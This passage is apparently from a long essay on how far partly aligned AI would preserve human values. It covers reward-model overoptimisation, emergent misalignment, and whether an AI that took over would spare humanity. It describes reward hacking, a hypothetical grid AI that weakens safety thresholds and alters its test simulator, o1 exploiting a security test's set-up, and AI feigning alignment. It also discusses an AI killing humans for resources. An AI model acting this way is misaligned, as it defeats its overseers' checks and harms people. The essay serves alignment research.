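An objective might include everything people care about but measure it inaccurately. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an AI that scores each option by its true value plus an error. Whether strong optimisation produces real value then depends on how often very large errors occur.

Adult height has light tails, which means that extreme cases become rare very quickly. Wealth has heavy tails, so extreme cases are much less rare. If two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both of them are probably very tall. If their fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. (Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.)

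An option's score is also the sum of its value and an error. Suppose the two are independent and both follow normal distributions, which have light tails. An option with an enormous score then probably has both a large error and a large value. If value and error have the same variance, on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is value. If the error has nine times the variance, only a tenth is, but the expected value still grows as the AI finds options with higher scores. If the error has heavy tails and the value doesn't, an enormous score is almost entirely error, and the option's expected value is about the same as that of an option picked at random.

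Kwa and colleagues consider language models trained with human feedback. Developers usually penalise such a model for moving too far from the original, using a measure of distance between probability distributions called KL divergence. The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly as before almost all the time, but once in a million outputs produce one that scores a billion. Its average score would rise by 1,000 and its KL divergence would be tiny, but users would be no better off. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the value achieved grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

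"No better off" here means no better than the original model, which may be quite useful. In the extremal Goodhart argument, the baseline is a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless. So the same result about errors can mean that training achieved nothing or that the universe is left with nothing of value, depending on the baseline.

To see which kind of error is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's output. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. For example, a model that produced the best string from the search 1% of the time would move a long way from the original model (over 13 units of KL divergence), but its average score would rise by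 less than 0.03. This is moderately reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest that the error is light-tailed without proving it.

Independence is probably the more serious problem. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimisation achieves nothing even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. The scores are accurate for very good and very bad options but not for mediocre ones. If the errors are large enough, the highest scores all go to overrated mediocre options. An AI whose mistakes were concentrated in this way could fail even if its errors were light-tailed.

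### Experiments on over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises for an imperfect reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised for the proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest, with n as large as 60,000.

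The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then declined. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted the formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The formula was chosen using only results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any improvement.

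Their graph puts the amount of optimisation on the horizontal axis and holds the quality of the objective fixed, so it isn't a payoff curve, but it does suggest that the payoff curve depends on how hard the AI optimises. The decline needs explaining, because the gold score should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors tend to have features people dislike, which would mean the errors aren't independent of value.

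The decline depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the wrong answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising for it does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design at a larger scale and asked how much good a given amount of data can do. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy, at any amount of optimisation, grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by about 41%. The exact formula is uncertain, because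 a plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well, but growth proportional to the data fits very badly.

This is closer to a payoff curve, since more comparisons should make a better objective. Its slope appears to become much shallower. But it shows the peak, so it describes an optimiser that stops at the right point. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the model move further from the original only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. Developers now also collect fresh human feedback and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the deterioration but brings smaller gains each time.

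*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like an incomplete list. It trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to satisfy written criteria for good medical or scientific answers, with a weak AI judge checking each criterion. A stronger judge scored the models' answers to separate test questions. In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the weak judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. That is a large loss, but the model kept about two-thirds of its best score.

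Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. In the largest model's science run, the decline shrank to between 16 and 18 points. Their intuition is that this helped because the list kept changing, so a trick that satisfied one criterion no longer earned a reward every time. They haven't established the mechanism.

The partial losses in these experiments are weak evidence for the graded view, because the worst the models could do was write bad answers. They couldn't take resources from anything else people value.

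### Where real AI may differ from the models

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to extend the argument to far more capable systems. They imagine an AI that manages an energy grid's software and whose goal is to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent AI couldn't have done either. They prove that an objective must contain a minimum amount of information about human preferences for a fully capable AI to pursue it safely. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. They suggest it could be millions of terabytes. They also prove that an AI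 with much less information can still improve on the status quo if its optimisation is limited enough.

The minimum depends on assuming that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular than that, so knowing that people dislike a blackout on Monday helps predict how they would feel about one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays very large even if similar outcomes share the same value, but they still assume that different groups of outcomes have unrelated values. An AI that can learn the general patterns in what people want may need far less information.

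Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a similar weakness, because it lets the AI reduce any missing attribute without harming the listed ones. Many real goods depend on each other. An objective that listed friendship and scientific discovery by living people, but left out food, would still give the AI a reason to feed them. This protects only the goods that the listed ones depend on, and a very capable AI might find ways to provide the listed goods without some of them.

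All these models also assume that the AI pursues the objective it is given. Training rewards certain behaviour, but a trained system might have goals that differ from the reward, or no single goal that it maximises.

Finally, the ten-goods result depends on the AI's objective giving the tenth good no weight. An AI that learns from human writing might instead give some weight to nearly everything people value, but get the proportions wrong. Suppose the goods multiply, and the AI maximises their product with the tenth good raised to the power 0.1 instead of 1. The AI then gives that good about 0.11 units, and the outcome is worth 26% of the best. With a power of 0.5 it is worth 84%, and with a power of 0.001 about 0.3%. So even when goods are complements, the value of the outcome can change gradually with the AI's objective, as long as the AI gives each good at least a little weight.

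## Values learned almost correctly: generated faces and a slightly wrong assistant

People who write down an objective for an AI are likely to forget some of the things they value and leave them out entirely. Language models instead learn what good conduct is from an enormous number of examples, so their mistakes may be milder. The best argument that partly aligned AI would preserve much of what people value depends on this difference.

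### What a learned model gets wrong

Katja Grace made the case in her 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* and expanded it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares values to human faces. Faces are complicated, and someone specifying one in writing might forget the nostrils, but software that learns from photographs produces convincing faces. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found almost nothing blatantly wrong with them, though she once got a face made of neon green goo.

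An adult listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, she writes, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that listing values this way was closer to the plan for AI when Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. A system that learns faces from a lot of data is more likely to get an ear slightly wrong than to leave out the nose.

Grace also asks how far an AI's values can be from ours before the future gets worse, and argues that the distance needn't be zero. People's values probably differ even after long reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on accidents in how they reflected. "Human values" therefore covers a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, you can expect a future no worse than one run by other humans, though you could still lose out if you had expected your own values to control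 a small share of the future. People also learn values partly from examples, so training an AI might produce a similar amount of variation, which more data should reduce.

She has trouble describing values that are close enough to ours to come out of such training but would still be disastrous. It is hard to see why an AI would ruin the universe because it had a slightly different concept of justice or gave satisfaction a little more weight relative to joy. A more worrying case is an AI that notices how little people do to change the world, infers that they like it as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it.

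If Grace is right, the payoff curve has a wide plateau near the top, and fairly ordinary training might reach it. She makes one large exception, for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Training might produce such an AI, and its real values could be almost anything, because training would reward the pretence whatever those values were. So d is small only if developers avoid creating such an AI.

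### Typical faces and extreme ones

The main reply is that a face generator learns to produce images that could have come from its training set, while a powerful agent looks for whatever scores highest by its own standard. Nate Soares answered Grace along these lines, saying that he would be impressed when the image a model scored as the most face-like possible still looked human.

Researchers have searched for images that make part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible. Without further constraints, they tend to get noise and odd repeating patterns. The network has learned to tell faces from the other pictures it is likely to be given, but this doesn't make it accurate on pictures nobody would ever take.

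Defenders of the analogy answer that people don't normally make pictures this way. Many image generators combine a model of what pictures are usually like with a score for what the user wants. The pictures are good when the score has moderate weight, and become strange only when the user gives it too much. In AI planners built on the same principle, giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. So learned concepts can guide a search well, as long as something keeps the search near familiar cases.

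However, people want a superintelligence partly because it could go beyond familiar cases. A plan to end ageing or settle other stars would be unlike anything in the training data, and a system limited to typical plans would probably get typical results. Some critics predict that a generator trained only on pictures without faces would struggle to make a good face, however hard its users pushed it. The best futures may be about as far from anything in our records as a face is from those pictures.

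Another defence is that an agent can have a value without searching for whatever would trigger it most strongly. Someone who wants a happy marriage doesn't look for the person who would most intensely set off their sense of "good partner". If they heard that a skilled con artist could do this, they would stay away. An AI that cared about people might likewise avoid plans that seemed wonderful only because they exploited a flaw in its judgement. This is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will act like the image search, but the AI would have to know that its judgement can fail, and care whether a plan is good or only seems good.

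The analogy has two further weaknesses. First, people can judge nearly perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but they are poor at judging whether an unfamiliar society would be good. An AI that learned from their judgements could therefore learn to prefer plans that look excellent but aren't. Second, the faces show what an AI can learn, while alignment depends on what it wants. An AI could know very accurately what people value without wanting the same things, as a con artist may with his victims.

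### When small errors stay small

Suppose an AI rates every possible future on a scale of 100 and is never wrong by more than 5 points. The best future is worth 100, so the AI rates it at least 95. The AI chooses the future it rates highest, so that future is also rated at least 95 and is worth at least 90. More generally, value isn't fragile if the error never exceeds ε, because the AI's choice then falls short of the best future by at most 2ε, however hard it searches.

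Suppose a different AI rates nearly every option perfectly, but one option in a million is worthless and the AI rates it above all the others. Its average error is only about a ten-thousandth of a point, far smaller than that of an AI that is often wrong by several points. A developer who tested it on a thousand random options would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. But if the AI considers a million random options before acting, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one of these worthless options, which it will then choose. With ten million options, this is almost certain.

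Soares's reply therefore shows that we can't draw conclusions about superintelligence directly from generated faces. Convincing faces are evidence that a model's typical errors are small, but the outcome of an extreme search depends on the model's largest errors. The reply doesn't show that learned values contain large errors, and it would fail if those values were accurate everywhere. Experiments on over-optimised reward models suggest that current reward models aren't accurate everywhere, although the models tested were small and learned from limited data.

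### An assistant with slightly wrong concepts

Carlsmith worries that always imagining paperclips, which are far from anything people value, makes value fragility seem more plausible than it should. He suggests instead imagining an AI that tries to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" but has a slightly wrong concept of each. He finds it much less clear how much this AI would have to optimise, and in which contexts, before it behaved radically differently from an assistant with the right concepts.

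He doesn't say what the mistakes are, but suppose the assistant thinks that helping means doing whatever the user will approve of afterwards, that harm means physical or financial injury, and that honesty means never stating a falsehood. It would still proofread a letter exactly as it should. If it advised a government, most of its advice would be useful, but it might leave out unwelcome facts and let officials become dependent on it. If it controlled every school and newspaper in the world, the easiest way to win approval might be to bring up people who approve of everything, which it could do without causing physical or financial injury or stating a falsehood.

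Its concepts are the same in all three cases, but it has more options in the later ones. We can make this exact for two moral theories that Carlsmith mentions. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, and average utilitarians want the highest average. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of people, so if the population is fixed, the two theories rank every option in the same order, and optimising harder for either one won't make them disagree.

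Once an agent can choose the size of the population, average and total utilitarianism can value the same outcomes very differently. An average utilitarian would prefer a million people with well-being of 100 to ten trillion people with well-being of 99. A total utilitarian would value the smaller world at about a ten-millionth of the larger one. A small disagreement can therefore be harmless under intense optimisation and disastrous under fairly mild optimisation, depending on what the agent can change.

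This suggests that one way to keep a slightly wrong assistant safe is to block the options that its mistakes would make attractive. An assistant that can draft a school timetable but can't alter what children learn has fewer ways to win approval artificially. However, it also can't help with anything that requires a forbidden option, and its makers have to guess which options to forbid.

Another way is to make the AI optimise less hard. A "quantiliser" ranks ordinary plans by its own score and picks at random from, say, the best 1%, instead of taking the very best. If one plan in a million is worthless but overrated, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 10,000, whereas an unrestrained search through enough plans would almost certainly find one. But after 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one bad choice is 63%. People could accept this for mistakes they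 can repair, but probably not for a mistake that makes them lose control of the world. The best 1% of ordinary plans also may not include one that cures ageing.

Developers could also give the AI rules about its own conduct instead of goals for the world. An AI that refuses to lie is different from one that aims to minimize the total number of lies, which might lie, or seize power, to prevent more lies. A slightly wrong rule against lying would permit some deception, but it wouldn't by itself give the AI a reason to remake society. The usual argument for value fragility concerns agents that rank whole futures and pursue the best one, so it applies less clearly to an AI whose values consist partly of rules.

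Developers may have commercial reasons to build AIs with such limits. Grace describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that tend to bring about some goal without taking every opportunity to pursue it. One might help a shop make money without ever looking for new ways to manipulate its customers' brains. Grace argues that if hard optimisation of slightly wrong goals tends to go badly, it will also cause smaller problems for users, who will then have reason to prefer weaker systems. She compares this to employers preferring staff who predictably follow the rules. But she accepts that the market will probably favour more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the user. A single developer could also undo the others' caution by building an unrestrained system, unless the other systems can contain it.

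In a 2019 post, Grace describes the danger as a race between the growth of AI's influence and people's ability to correct it. If AI spreads through the economy without a sudden takeover, people can keep modifying it, changing its role and building replacements. Corporations and political competition are already imperfectly aligned with what most people want, and laws and social pressure partly correct them. Grace thinks it isn't obvious that imperfect AI would be worse, and that it might even help people make corrections. If correction eventually stopped, the values fixed in place at that point might be good enough to produce "a wondrous utopia", though not the best possible one.

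She presents this as a quick judgement about the size of different effects, not a forecast from a model. It is still perhaps the clearest route to a partly good outcome. People wouldn't need to get an AI's values right the first time, as long as they fixed the worst errors while they still could.

### Does one bad lesson stay contained?

In the example of a missing good, an error in one part of the objective left the rest intact. Experiments on language models, however, suggest that errors in learned values can spread. These experiments use fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

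In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, on topics such as power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later work distinguished it from an ordinary jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The fine-tuned models could still refuse directly harmful requests while becoming more misaligned elsewhere. Others have since produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appears even when fine-tuning trains only a single, very small set of added weights.

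The effect can be large. In one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

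One explanation is that the model learns something about its own character as well as about the subject of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports evidence for this. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and seemed to correspond to a persona, a character the model could adopt. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the figure to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona's activity to a model without the bad training also made it broadly misaligned.

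If values are linked in this way, full success may be easier and partial success rarer. In the earlier illustration, a 90% chance of capturing each of ten essential values gave only about a 35% chance of capturing them all, because the errors were independent. If the model instead captures either all ten or none, the chance of capturing them all rises to 90%, but in the remaining 10% of cases it captures none.

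The links appear incomplete, though. The researchers who trained Llama on financial data also tried to repair the model by shifting its internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. Two versions of the method raised its MASK score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its starting score. Its other conduct also improved but did not fully recover, with 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers still misaligned.

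Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the damage as broad but uneven across questions. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while keeping better values elsewhere, but found no strong examples of this. They also found that a model's internal activity before the bad training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

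Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. Models seemed to recover almost immediately after training on a few good examples, mostly because of differences in response length. Once the experimenters corrected for length, they could push models back and forth between misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across kinds and sizes of model, but notes that nobody has settled why narrow training has such broad effects. It also notes that researchers who measure a model's safety only after fine-tuning may count faults it already had. Its benchmark measures the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful data set with a matched harmless one.

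These experiments don't directly test Grace's claim, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad conduct, whereas she was considering small errors left over from an attempt to teach good values. The results show that an error can spread beyond the subject where it began, which weakens the comparison with a slightly misshapen ear. They don't show that every small error spreads.

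Models in ordinary use are also only partly aligned. Before its financial training, Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers in the experiment, yet it scored only 56.3% for honesty. People get a lot of useful work from models with faults like this. A false answer wastes an afternoon or leads to a bad decision, but the model's other answers are still useful.

This is evidence for the graded view as long as humans remain in control. Such models mostly choose among familiar options, and people can check their work, retrain them or stop using them. A misaligned AI that had taken over would face none of these limits, and could search for options that scored very highly by its mistaken values. Nobody can safely test how well an imperfect model would behave in that position, because the test would require giving it power that people couldn't take back.

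## Leaving Earth its sunlight: what it would cost an AI to spare humanity

An AI with partly human values might preserve some of what people care about. If its values had nothing to do with people, it wouldn't aim to do this, but people might still hope to survive its takeover because they need so little. The AI could take nearly all of space and still leave Earth alone. How likely it is to spare Earth depends partly on how much it would have to give up.

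### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life. It takes whatever energy and matter it can use.

Most of the energy nearby is in the Sun. To collect it, the AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and catches most of its light. Earth would then freeze, even if no machine touched it.

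The AI could also burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he did years earlier and hasn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning everything alive on Earth would give about as much energy as the Sun puts out in 0.4 milliseconds. The AI could use the Sun as well, so it would still gain from burning the biosphere as long as that yielded more energy than it used up. Extra energy early on could speed up its research or its first spacecraft.

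Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if humans alone might not. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill people than to monitor them all or make every piece of infrastructure safe from whatever they build next.

The risk that humans will cause trouble looks like a weaker reason to kill them once the AI has full control. A commenter under the post replies that guarding every person with several superintelligent AIs would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in the same comments that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. He accepts that a weaker AI, still fighting for control, might find killing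 most people the easiest way to win.

The argument also assumes that the AI wants a great deal of energy, but some AIs might be satisfied with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky defends the assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, republished. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training them to do so rewards persistence. His example is a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The software that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up, started a new copy of the software, and had it print the answer.

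This shows persistence on an assigned task, which is far less than wanting a whole star. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one AI that wants that much, since it would block Earth's sunlight unless other AIs stopped it. He also thinks an AI with modest wants might build a more ambitious successor, because doing so would satisfy those wants too.

### The price of the sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to rebut a claim he often hears from "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. They say superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He answers by working out what Earth's sunlight is worth.

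Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and orbits at a distance d of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up that share of its income.

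The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky says Arnault will refuse if you ask him for $77. He could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason to spend it. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and nearly everything he could have bought would remain unbought.

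Yudkowsky intends this as a narrow point, that the size of the solar system wouldn't make an AI want to help people. He isn't claiming that Arnault never gives money away, and the comparison doesn't show that an AI would have no wish to help. An AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it.

Perhaps humans could trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

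But the example assumes that Sylvania will survive and keep its land. Freedonia might gain more by taking the land than by trading. Trade could save humanity only if people used Earth's sunlight to produce something worth more to the AI than what it could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky compares this hope to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if he badly wanted one, he could buy it for less elsewhere. Horses worked for people until cars arrived, and then many were no longer worth the cost of their hay. Soares argues that a capable enough AI could take people apart and build better trading partners from the pieces.

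The figure of $77 assumes that the hole follows Earth around the Sun, so collectors have to move or turn aside as Earth passes behind them. A simpler design would leave a permanent gap along Earth's whole yearly path. At Earth's distance this gap is a band of length 2πd and width 2R, which takes up R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 94,000 times the cost of the moving hole, and Arnault's bill rises to about $7 million. (Both figures treat the Sun as a point. The real Sun is much wider than Earth, so a shell close to it would need bigger gaps to let full sunlight through. Most of the extra light would miss Earth, though, and collectors farther out could catch it.)

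Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for sunlight might not be enough to keep Earth habitable. The sphere eventually gives off nearly all the energy it collects as heat, and according to *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), this waste heat would act as a greenhouse for the entire inner solar system. If a sphere inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much heat from the sphere as it now gets from the Sun, on top of its usual sunlight. By a simple estimate, this would warm Earth by nearly 50°C. So the AI would also have to point its waste heat away from Earth or shade the planet from it.

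### The price of delay

The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars that a civilisation starting from Earth might reach, so a small fraction of its light is a negligible share of the cosmic endowment. Even while the Sun is the AI's only large source of power, the loss is slight. Suppose the AI spends ten years in the solar system before it expands, and its progress is proportional to its energy. The moving hole would then delay it by about 0.14 seconds, and the permanent gap by a little under four hours.

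Protecting Earth during the AI's early growth could delay the AI longer than leaving Earth its sunlight would. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible and more important danger to people than a Dyson sphere. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Industry would produce that much heat at roughly a hundred times humanity's present power use, which is fewer than seven doublings. After that, the AI would have to slow its growth, move its factories into space, or make Earth unlivable.

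Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year". He adds that people who expect AI to advance as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares do should probably expect a delay of hours or days. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the slowdown would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

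Any delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Each year a few of them pass the point where even a signal sent at the speed of light could never catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that everything we could still affect lies within 16.5 billion light years, and that this radius is shrinking by about one light year a year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 / 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion.

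| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 15 |
| 5,000 years | 1 in a million | 15,000 |

Christiano estimates the AI's total gain from killing humans at between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, which matches a delay of between two days and five years. Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth" also fits. Both delays are guesses, and only the conversion from delay to lost galaxies rests on physics. But the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much, because the delay would have to last 5,000 years before the AI lost even a millionth of what it could reach.

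The proportions are also much the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. But they depend on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, because this kind of horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion is accelerating (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). If the acceleration stopped, galaxies would no longer move out of reach in this way, and an AI that waited would probably lose even less.

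Ord, writing about humanity's own plans, concludes that there is no hurry. A year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. A patient AI could make the same calculation. But a month's delay would still lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, and an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to give up even one star for them.

Some AIs would lose much more by waiting. An impatient AI might value resources 1% less for every month it had to wait. Competition could have a similar effect. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to protect Earth. Its rival is then twice as big. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the AI that waited gets a third instead of a half, although the total has hardly changed. Both could avoid this by agreeing to wait, so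 the danger is greatest when AIs are at war or can't trust each other's promises. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

Greenblatt mentions that people and organisations almost never get around to things they care about only slightly, even when those things require few resources, because arranging them takes effort. An AI that cared only slightly about humanity might likewise not get around to sparing it, though he thinks an AI already running an enormous industrial project would be better placed to take care of small things.

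### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI could also keep people alive without keeping Earth as it is. Greenblatt ranks three options by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic damage to its environment, would use the most, though he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would use less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, would use the least, and might take about a trillionth or less.

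Human bodies need very little energy. A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky himself gives this figure, which is about five-millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food and running the shelters would take much more, but even a thousand times as much energy would be only two-trillionths of the Sun's output. The main burden on the AI would probably be building shelters for everyone before the planet became unlivable.

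Uploading people, the option that takes the fewest resources, may not count as survival. Some people would regard an upload as themselves, and others would regard it as a copy made after their death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI uploads them without their consent and they wouldn't accept it on reflection. People in shelters would be alive, but they would have lost their homes and the natural world. An AI willing to give up a few resources, but not as many as a habitable Earth requires, might therefore keep people alive but confined.

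These estimates don't settle whether an AI would spare anyone. Yudkowsky calculates that leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but he argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't give up any, however small the share. Christiano starts from equally small numbers and concludes that very slight preferences would outweigh them, including a slight preference for being rid of people. They disagree about whether the AI will have any reason to give up the resources, either because it cares about humans a little or because someone else gives it an incentive.

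## An AI that cares about humans by one part in a trillion

In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated whether an AI would care about people at all, in the comments on Soares's LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares hopes for a universe in which many kinds of minds flourish, but he thinks this hope comes from human nature and that an AI needn't share it. Christiano agrees, but he objects to a further claim he finds implied in Soares's and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

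### How little kindness would be enough

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. Someone who tries to work out what existing cows want, and to let them have it, is being kind in this sense, unlike someone who breeds prettier cows to satisfy their own taste.

Sparing humanity would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so only tiny shares matter here. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year in total. He thinks most people and societies would spend far more than a trillionth of what they have on all sorts of causes, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. He also thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth ($100 million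 a year, or just over a cent per person) on whatever weak beings happen to be around.

He accepts that the exact level of kindness matters. An AI that cares about humans by one part in a trillion might only upload them, but he doesn't think they have to die if it cares by one part in a billion.

### The argument from the human example

Christiano gets the impression that Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% confident that an AI's kindness will be less than one part in a trillion. Humans are the only example of highly intelligent minds so far, and he puts their kindness above one part in a million. He asks why AIs should be a million times less kind.

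He expects at least a trace of kindness partly because minds probably have messy preferences with many parts. Suppose a mind has a trillion small preferences of equal weight, and each independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is then 63%. If the preferences all come from a single goal, so that they are kind or unkind together, the chance is only one in a trillion. Nobody knows how many separate preferences an AI will have or how independent they will be, and the argument depends on both.

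Christiano's other reason is that there is almost no selection against such a small amount of kindness. Evolution and AI training tend to remove traits that hurt performance, but a mind that spends a trillionth of its resources on others performs almost exactly as well as one that spends nothing. This step is stronger because it follows from the size of the share and doesn't depend on a theory of how minds work. However, training can also change traits that nobody is selecting for or against, as emergent misalignment shows. A trace of kindness might appear or disappear as a side effect in the same way.

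Christiano then answers several objections. One is that nobody knows how to align AI, to which he replies that nobody set out to make humans kind either.

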